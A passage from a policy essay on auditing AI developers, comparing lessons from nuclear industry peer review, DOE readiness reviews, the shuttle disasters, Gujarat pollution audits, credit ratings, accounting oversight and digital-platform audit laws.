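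INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, whose dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million. Its staff of roughly 375 includes engineers on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. A full review brings 18 to 25 specialists, many from other plants, and the visit in between uses a smaller team. The reviewers watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and observe refuelling and maintenance where they can. They compare what they see with written objectives covering 15 areas, such as engineering, training and radiological protection. The team then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and briefs the company's chief executive.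 It often adds impressions it cannot yet prove, so the company can act before performance suffers.

INPO keeps the scores from the public, but chief executives have to discuss them with one another. They meet several times a year and must attend when the subject is plant evaluations. Claims Journal (2010) reported that executives of weak plants must answer for them at these meetings. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station and knew less about some of its coal units.

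If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. Suspension would threaten the company's insurance. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a plant must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual insurer. The insurer also receives INPO's reports and uses them to set premiums.

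INPO turns to the NRC as a last resort. When INPO finds something a company must report by law, it tells the company first and makes sure the NRC finds out if the company doesn't report it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a case in which INPO got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. INPO could do this only because the NRC can revoke a licence.

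INPO also turns what its reviewers learn into rules, while Dean Ball's plan for AI auditors does little to ensure that this happens. In late 2016, INPO noticed that operators were making basic mistakes more often. Its teams made more than 20 visits over the next two years to find out why, and INPO issued recommendations that every member had to follow. INPO reports a lasting improvement. Members had already agreed to treat its most serious recommendations as compulsory, so no legislature had to act.

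### Did reactors become safer because of it?

The best-known study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, is favourable. It draws on well over one hundred interviews to describe an industry with appalling safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident and far more discipline afterwards. The title refers to the operators' realization that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all. Interviews are a good way to learn how INPO influenced managers, but they cannot show how many accidents it prevented, and insiders may overrate reforms they took part in.

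Plant performance did improve. By INPO's account, unplanned and extended shutdowns have become much rarer over the past decade, and safety systems have become more reliable. Radiation doses and industrial accidents are near their lowest levels ever. But emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious plant events from their 2021 level. INPO also points to a fall in the number of plants with poor scores, but this is weaker evidence because INPO awards the scores.

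Many other things changed over the same years. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered better control rooms and more operator training, and it increased its own inspections. Operators also gained decades of experience. Even the industry's trade association, NEI, attributes 20 years of improvement not only to INPO but also to the companies' own safety culture, a strong regulator and a shift towards risk-based rules (*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, 2020).

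Researchers cannot separate these causes by comparing plants inside INPO with plants outside it, because every American operator belongs. Outsiders also cannot check whether plants with bad scores later have more trouble, because the scores are secret.

Some researchers have compared American plants with one another, but they were testing other explanations. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review had fewer reportable safety events once running, even after adjusting for many other factors. This modestly supports the idea that close scrutiny helps, but the scrutiny came from the government.

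Deregulation allowed another comparison. Starting around the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that competed to sell power. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. LSE (2014), in a summary of the research, cautions that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are so rare. A later paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data and methods used in this kind of research. The effect became much smaller and was not statistically significant when the analysis stopped before 2008.

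None of this work isolates INPO's effect, and it may be too late to do so. INPO probably helped, since its reviewers found specific faults and its members fixed them, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened with the NRC alone. The deregulation studies support a narrower conclusion, that INPO's system survived the arrival of competition with no clear sign that reactors under new owners became more dangerous.

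Expert reviewers can also miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO and the NRC had failed to catch the damage as it built up over several years. In 2003 INPO began sending specialist teams to look for this kind of corrosion.

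### What confidentiality buys and costs

INPO's officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that INPO kept its reports secret because staff would be less candid if they were public. They also argued that publication would make companies defensive and lead them to aim to satisfy requirements instead of doing better (GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). NERC's readiness teams probably faced the same problem once violations could bring fines.

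GAO also found that over two years the NRC had dropped about 12 planned public notices warning plants of possible safety problems, because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued about 90 such notices a year. One of the dropped notices concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. Operators learned of the problem, but people living near the plants might not have. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already warned the industry.

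The regulator can also come to rely on the private reviewers. In 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing something similar. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But the NRC had only just begun requiring its inspectors to read every INPO evaluation, after a House subcommittee complained that nobody had reviewed certain INPO reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire before the NRC licensed it.

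The NRC and INPO have settled on making facts public and keeping opinions private. A company must report significant events to the NRC, which publishes the reports. INPO's judgement of the company's managers stays private. NRC inspectors stationed at the plant can read it, but they may not take a copy or base enforcement on it.

An AI regime could make the same division, with developers publishing incidents and test results while reviewers say in private, for example, that a head of testing lacked the authority to stop a launch. Under the White House accord, auditors report privately to the company's own board, but the accord lacks the other parts of INPO's system. INPO's findings also go to an insurer and federal inspectors, and rival chief executives hear how the plant performed.

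### The readiness review as a gate

INPO mostly judges plants that are already running, while the US Energy Department (DOE) uses readiness reviews to decide whether one of its own nuclear facilities may start. Private contractors run most of these facilities, which include weapons plants and laboratories. DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart* (2026) sets the current rules for facilities in the two highest hazard categories, where an accident could do significant harm beyond the immediate work area.

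The contractor should notify DOE at least 90 days before the review and submit a plan for it. The plan lists specific, measurable prerequisites, such as finished training, approved procedures and a successful test of all systems together. The contractor must meet every prerequisite before the review begins, or get approval for a temporary substitute. This stops the contractor from using the reviewers to find out what it still has to do.

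The team's leader must not have direct responsibility for the facility, and DOE applies the same rule to other members as far as possible. Every member needs documented experience in the area they assess. The team normally spends a week reading documents, a week on site interviewing staff and watching them work, and a week writing the report. In the report, the team must state whether the contractor has put the agreed safety requirements into practice and whether, in its opinion, the public, workers and the environment will be adequately protected. Members who disagree can write a minority opinion.

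Each fault becomes either a "pre-start" finding, which the contractor must fix before operations begin, or a "post-start" finding, which needs only an approved plan for fixing it later. A finding has to identify a requirement that the contractor failed to meet, so reviewers cannot hold up a facility just because they feel uneasy. But some requirements are broad, such as the one that managers and staff must show by their actions that they give safety a high priority.

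The review team does not make the final decision. On DOE's own sites, the official who does depends on what is starting:

| What is starting | Who can authorize it |
|---|---|
| A reactor, for the first time | The Secretary of Energy or a delegate |
| A newly built facility other than a reactor | A DOE safety official or a delegate |
| A facility that DOE had shut down for safety reasons | A DOE safety official or a delegate |
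| A facility idle for more than 24 months, or one with major modifications | A senior official of the contractor |

When the contractor authorizes the start, it also runs the review. Its reviewers may not assess work they are directly responsible for, but they and the official who decides still work for, or were chosen by, the company that wants to start.

DOE has also reduced the range of cases that require a readiness review over time. The DOE (2000) version treated a shutdown as extended after 6 or 12 months, depending on the hazard, compared with 24 months now. DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) still covered a third, less hazardous category of facility, which the 2026 order leaves out. These changes may be sensible, but they are hard to judge from accident records because serious accidents are rare with or without a review.

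A gate of this kind would have helped Alder, the fictional AI developer that ran its cyber test with half the tools disconnected. If release had required a full trial with every tool working, Alder's engineers would have found the error before the reviewers arrived. If they had missed it, a reviewer watching the test could have recorded a pre-start finding, and Alder would have had to repeat the test.

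### Challenger and Columbia

NASA had a more elaborate review process for the space shuttle. Before each launch, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Managers at NASA's field centres reviewed those certificates and reported to the shuttle programme's managers, who reported to headquarters. The last stage, the flight readiness review, took place about two weeks before launch. Challenger and Columbia both passed it before their final flights. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard each shuttle.

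The presidential commission on Challenger, chaired by William Rogers, traced the accident to a joint in one of the booster rockets. The joint's rubber O-ring seals were supposed to keep hot gas in, but the gas had damaged them on earlier flights. In 1985 managers at NASA's Marshall centre ruled that the boosters should not fly until the problem was fixed. They then waived the rule for six launches in a row. Challenger flew with no record of either the rule or a waiver. The commission concluded that NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had accepted growing risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time".

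On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the boosters had flown. Marshall's managers objected. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. NASA's reviews depended on people at each level passing bad news upwards. Marshall's managers didn't report the argument, so the senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about it.

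NASA also knew about Columbia's fault before the accident. Pieces of insulating foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on most of the flights for which NASA had usable photographs, although the design rules required that nothing hit the orbiter. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers accepted the argument that the tank was safe because foam had never caused a disaster, and gave engineers until after that launch to explain why the foam had come off. In DOE's terms, they turned a pre-start finding into a post-start one. Two flights after the October strike, foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing. While the crew was still in orbit, the chair of the mission management team wrote in an email that the earlier argument for flying was "lousy".

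Engineers tried three times during the flight to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal 17 years earlier. The board also blamed pressure to build the International Space Station on schedule. It recommended a separate technical authority, with no responsibility for costs or deadlines, that would approve every waiver and verify launch readiness.

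DOE's rules would prevent some of these failures. They put the burden of proof on the contractor and let dissenting reviewers record their objections in a minority opinion. But only members of the review team can file one, and the engineers who knew most about the O-rings were not reviewers. The rules also let a contractor's own official approve some restarts, and that official may face deadline pressure, as NASA's managers did.

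AI developers could make the same mistakes. A company that has released five models after brief tests may take the lack of a disaster as proof that brief tests are enough. An outside reviewer should therefore ask for the list of waived requirements as well as the test results, and find out who has argued against the release.

### Which of INPO's conditions hold for AI?

Many researchers look to nuclear power as a model for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, describes work on domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on circumstances that AI developers only partly share.

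Nuclear operators had a strong reason to police one another because the public and the NRC blamed the whole industry for Three Mile Island. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI developers also share a reputation, but that each has an incentive to cut corners and let competitors bear most of the damage. The restrictions of June 2026 support both points. They affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but when Fable went offline, its customers could switch to a rival's model. In 1979 most nuclear utilities had regional monopolies, so they could not take customers from one another.

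A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to emerge in court. Other nuclear operators pressed the two sides to settle before more came out.

Nuclear operators also profit from much of what INPO asks for, since a well-maintained reactor shuts down less often and sells more electricity. An AI developer similarly gains from fixing everyday errors that annoy customers, but it gains much less from finding out that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger doesn't reduce sales until someone tries to make one.

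Visiting peers can judge a reactor quickly because they run similar ones at their own plants. American reactors come in two main types, and most have operated for decades. AI developers train their models in broadly similar ways and face common problems, such as protecting model weights and deciding when to delay a release, so an engineer from one developer could judge much of another's work. INPO's two-year cycle and NERC's three-year cycle would both be too slow for the models themselves, although INPO also collects operating data every month and watches for signs of decline between visits.

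Candour would probably be the hardest condition to reproduce. INPO's members send it reports of their mistakes, the most urgent within six working days, and lend it engineers who spend up to two years learning how other plants work. Frontier developers have too many valuable secrets to lend engineers to one another like this. The oil industry faced a similar problem after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that the national commission on the spill asked whether oil companies could create their own INPO to supplement government oversight. The commission titled its chapter on the industry's safety culture *Safety is not proprietary*. AI developers could start by sharing incidents, failed safeguards and security lessons, but not training methods.

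Insurance puts less pressure on AI developers than on nuclear operators. In 2025 several insurers were selling cover for AI products, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found that it extended only to small and medium-sized accidents. Insurance does not guarantee careful inspection either. A conventional insurer covered American nuclear plants for harm to the public before Three Mile Island, and the accident still happened. The operators' own mutual insurer may work better because each member pays for the others' losses.

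The clearest difference between nuclear power and AI is that nuclear power has a strong regulator. The NRC has inspectors at every plant, can fine an operator and can take away its licence. No American agency has comparable standing powers over AI developers, as the improvised order against Fable showed, and the European Commission has had its powers only since August 2026. An AI version of INPO could begin private reviews without a strong regulator, as voluntary auditors are doing now. But if a developer ignored a serious finding, the reviewers could not report it to anyone with the power to make the company fix it.

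## Do auditors paid by the audited company report the truth?

Nuclear operators pay for INPO's reviews through dues to a common body, so no plant can replace a team that gives it a bad score. Under Illinois's law, each AI developer will choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and a company that expects bad news can look for a more lenient auditor. Researchers measured how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat by comparing pollution auditors' reports with what was in the factories' smoke and wastewater.

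### The ordinary system in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court ordered environmental audits of highly polluting plants in 1996, after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Each plant must hire an auditor every year. The auditor's team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules require auditors to have technical degrees and renew their certification every two years. A firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file inaccurate reports.

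*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plant owners all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

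### A randomized reform

With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran their experiment on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
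| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who re-checks the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges usually came about ten days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew that re-checks would happen but not where. The accuracy bonus depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'.

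Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked readings from a sample of ordinary audits without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported about 85% of these readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56% were. The readings for soot and dust were especially suspicious. Auditors put 73% of them between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

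The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about five. Some auditors still misreported, since too many soot readings fell just under the limit. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Readers could therefore learn little about the reliability of a firm's reports from its reputation or technical skill unless they also knew who had hired it.

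About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to shut down. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group inflate the estimate, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The size of the effect on pollution is much less certain than the effect on auditors' honesty.

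About three in ten plants under each system submitted no audit report in a given year. Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this and found much the same effect on reporting, but audit reform can do little about a company that avoids being audited.

### Which part made the difference?

The experiment cannot answer this. Each reformed plant got the whole package, and 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately.

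Two comparisons suggest that the accuracy bonus and the re-checks each made auditors more accurate. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began. Auditors who had recently been through a re-check also became more accurate at their ordinary plants, apparently because they realized that the colleges might re-check those too. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

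Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If an auditor earns more but nobody re-checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If colleges re-check the work but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win work. Random assignment does not help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

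This makes Gujarat's decision after the experiment worrying. The regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), it had not introduced on-site re-checks four years later, and its officials reviewed the audit reports themselves. An official cannot tell from a report alone whether somebody invented a number just below the limit. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. The experiment provides no evidence that this partial version works.

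India's national government has since copied part of the idea. Its Environment Audit Rules, in force since 29 August 2025, assign auditors at random and forbid them to audit projects where they have financial, family or professional ties, including earlier consulting work. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report normally prevails. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing the agency to certify the auditors.

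### Factory auditors

Gujarat's plants both chose and paid their auditors. In some other trades, researchers have been able to study payment more or less separately from the choice of auditor.

Clothing brands and other multinationals send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for child labour, locked fire exits and similar problems. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. Each audit was paid for by the brand, the factory or the factory's agent. The brand nearly always decided who paid, and the auditing company's staff said this decision did not depend on how many violations a factory had.

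Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so the difference does not simply reflect brands paying for audits of worse factories. But nobody re-checked the factories, so the study could count only the violations that auditors recorded, not the ones they missed.

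The effect is far smaller than the one in Gujarat, though the two studies measured different things. One plausible reason is that the auditing company worked for the brand regardless of who paid. A factory that disliked its report usually could not hire a different auditor. If that explanation is right, taking the choice of auditor away from AI developers would matter more than changing who pays the fee.

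Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. But a team whose best-trained member had taken nine training courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. For AI audits, skill may therefore deserve at least as much attention as payment.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings, but the agencies later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made this change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so researchers can compare the two agencies over the four years when only Moody's charged issuers.

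Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's credit ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After S&P started charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. If AI auditors behaved the same way, audits would be least reliable at the largest developers, which can offer auditors the most work.

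Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that a contract with the issuer should give a rating agency more private information about the company. AI auditors depend on private information even more than rating agencies do, so a hostile relationship with the developer could make an audit worse.

The agencies' record before the 2008 financial crisis is harder to defend. They rated collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans or bonds and divide the income into layers. Investors in the top layer get paid first, so that layer usually received the highest rating, AAA. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examined 916 CDOs that one of the three main agencies rated between 1997 and 2007. It compared the size of each AAA layer with the size the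 agency's own computer model supported.

On average, the agency gave AAA ratings to an extra 12.1% of each CDO. Analysts may adjust a model's output for good reasons, such as an experienced manager or an insurance policy, but Griffin and Tang found that such factors did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades. Issuers paid for all these ratings, so the study cannot show what the agency would have done if investors had paid. But the agency had a strong financial motive. According to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products like CDOs.

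An AI audit regime could make such adjustments easier to spot by requiring auditors to record the raw test results and explain any conclusion more favourable than those results suggest. A regulator could later check whether the explanations are justified and whether they are more common for large clients.

### Inspecting the auditors

American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress left this arrangement in place but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, ending more than 50 years of self-regulation by the profession. The board inspects each audit firm's work every year or every three years, depending on how many public clients the firm has, as *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* describes.

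*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Leuz, 2015) summarizes research by Leuz, Brandon Gipper and Mark Maffett on whether the inspections helped. The new regime reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, which firm audited them and when inspectors visited that firm. The researchers could therefore compare companies already under the regime with those that were not. They measured how strongly share prices moved when a company announced unexpectedly high or low earnings, because investors should react more if they trust the figures.

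*Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, another version of the research, found that investors reacted significantly more strongly once inspections had begun. This supports public inspection even where companies keep paying their auditors. But the finding is about investors' trust, and nobody re-measured the companies' accounts as the colleges re-measured smoke. Leuz and Gipper also held positions at the board while they studied it. An audit report should disclose that kind of tie, though it does not make their result wrong.

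### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of client-paid audits reply that an auditor's business depends on its credibility. If customers, insurers and governments learn that an auditor passes every company, its reports become worthless, and it loses far more than one client's fee. An auditor with many clients has the most to lose. Repeat business may also help, because a returning auditor already knows the company's systems and can spend more time looking for problems.

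There is some evidence that concern for reputation encourages auditors to report accurately. Duflo and colleagues note signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's ordinary market, and they expect auditors to behave better in markets with only a few large firms. But reputation did not prevent widespread false reporting in Gujarat, and they note that even very concentrated American markets have failed to keep reports reliable without public oversight.

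Credit rating agencies are the clearest example. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies raised their CDO ratings above what their models supported when a competitor used more lenient assumptions, even though the few famous firms that dominated the market had decades of reputation to protect. AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, so a second opinion from an agency in the same market gave little protection.

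Reputation works only if people find out when an auditor is wrong. Investors eventually learn whether a borrower has repaid. But if an auditor misses an AI model's ability to help design a weapon, the mistake may come to light only after a disaster, or never, if nobody tries to use that ability. Re-checks would reveal mistakes much sooner, so they could make reputation more effective as well as deter dishonesty directly.

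### Choosing and paying AI auditors

Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result. Both rules are sensible, but many of Gujarat's ordinary auditors could probably have met them. An auditor that owns no shares in the client and charges a flat fee still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

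Having government choose the auditor, as ARI proposes for one of its two verifiers, would remove that pressure more directly, as would assigning highly rated evaluators at random, which Anthropic suggests. Officials could still leave unwelcome auditors off the list of candidates. Published entry requirements would make that harder, though officials could write them to exclude a particular group.

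An AI auditor may need months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, so randomly assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to do this kind of initial work. A regulator could assign an auditor to a developer for three years, bar the developer from dismissing it, and replace some of the individual auditors each year so that at least part of the team is new to the company.

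Audit fees could come from a common fund, as in ARI's plan. Each fee should reflect the work involved, because price competition in Gujarat pushed fees below the cost of a proper audit. If a developer paid $150,000 for an audit that should cost at least $1 million, its regulator should ask what the auditor left out.

Some AI audit work would be easy to re-check. Suppose an auditor reports that the newest model from Alder, the fictional developer, failed to break into a test network in 20 attempts. Alder could keep a copy of that exact model and its tools, and a second team could repeat a few of the attempts two weeks later. Unlike a factory's smoke, which varies from day to day, the copy would not have changed. If the model broke in this time, the reason might be that the second team was more skilful, not that the first had lied, but the regulator would want to know about the break-in either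 way.

Judgements are harder to re-check. If the auditor concludes that Alder's managers would stop a dangerous launch, there is no correct reading to compare this with, and a bonus for agreeing with a second team could encourage both to give the expected answer. A regulator could instead plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it, which is similar to an approach that Duflo and colleagues cite from economic theory. For instance, Alder might secretly disconnect half the model's tools during a test, with the regulator's agreement. An auditor who did not notice would lose the bonus or have to explain the failure.

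### A small pool of experts

Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment, and more of them wanted work under the reformed rules than could get it. Only a handful of groups have examined frontier developers from the inside, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Choosing randomly among three or four groups that have all worked for the same developers would change little at first, but paying them from a common fund would still stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with more business.

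People also move between auditors and developers. An auditor who hopes to join Alder next year may hesitate to embarrass its managers, even if Alder has no say in the auditor's current pay. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before such moves, public registers of conflicts of interest, and limits on selling other services to an audited company.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave too few auditors who understand the technology. AI engineers earn so much that a two-year ban on joining a developer could cost an auditor a great deal of money, and many would refuse the job. The ban could apply only to lead auditors and only to the developers they had examined, leaving them free to work for other developers. Specialists could face a shorter wait if someone without ties to the developer reviewed their findings. An audit fund could also pay lead auditors during the waiting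 period, which would be expensive but would let a regulator recruit people the developers also want to hire.

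## Do mandatory audits change what companies do?

An accurate audit report protects nobody if the company ignores it. In Gujarat, pollution fell modestly when audits became more honest, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Workplace inspections in California provide stronger evidence that outside checks can change what companies do. Two newer laws, in New York City and the European Union, require audits of digital systems, with more mixed results.

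### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. Inspectors usually go where somebody has just been hurt, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so without random selection a before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of inspections.

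The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and the cost of their injury claims was 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers found no significant effect on sales, jobs, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

The comparison was not fully random. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the random draw for inspections, so they matched each inspected firm with one from the same industry and region. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes it unlikely that the matching explains the whole result. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the causal evidence as "moderate".

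In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained that the team used insurance claims instead of companies' own injury logs because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. AI regulators will have the same difficulty if they judge audits by the number of incidents developers report.

Cal/OSHA can fine employers, but the study cannot separate the effect of fearing a fine from the effects of the inspector's advice or managers' renewed attention to safety. It is evidence for the combined effect of a system in which a public inspector, not chosen by the company, checks for known hazards and can penalize the company for them. In Illinois, the developer will choose a private auditor, and a bad report will not by itself trigger a penalty.

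Levine also warned against judging voluntary schemes by their members' records. Workplaces in a federal recognition programme had injury rates far below average, but they needed a low rate to join and stay. Developers that volunteer for audits may likewise have been more careful before they were audited.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and they must post the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

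Few employers have posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no posted audit might be breaking the law, using a tool that the law does not cover, or using no tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

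According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. City officials had found one potential breach among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints. Officials had particular trouble when employers disclosed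 no AI use and posted no audit, according to a summary from the comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants in those cases often do not know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

Illinois avoids part of this problem because it uses computing power and revenue thresholds to determine which developers need an audit. If a developer is clearly above both thresholds but publishes no audit summary, officials will know something is wrong.

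### What auditors found at large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act. The auditor gives a separate opinion on each duty, and the company publishes a response.

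Most companies did publish their audits. Nineteen services were covered in the first round, in late 2024, and 23 in the second, a year later. The accounting firm KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds:

| Duty | Negative opinions, first round | Negative opinions, second round |
|---|---|---|
| All duties together | 11% | 6% |
| No manipulative design | About 26% | 5% |
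| A feed that does not use profiling | 22% | 0% |
| Prompt notice of decisions on reported content, with ways to appeal | 15% | 43% |
| Priority for reports from approved organizations | 0% | 23% |

The overall improvement is encouraging but hard to interpret. Four services were new in the second round, and the percentages for all duties exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. KPMG also audits platforms under the DSA, so it is partly describing its own profession's work.

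The auditors' overall verdicts are even less informative, and few people would use them to rank the services by safety. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative verdict. The only fully positive verdict went to Stripchat, a pornography site. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion on any duty in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative opinions in the second.

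### Auditing without benchmarks

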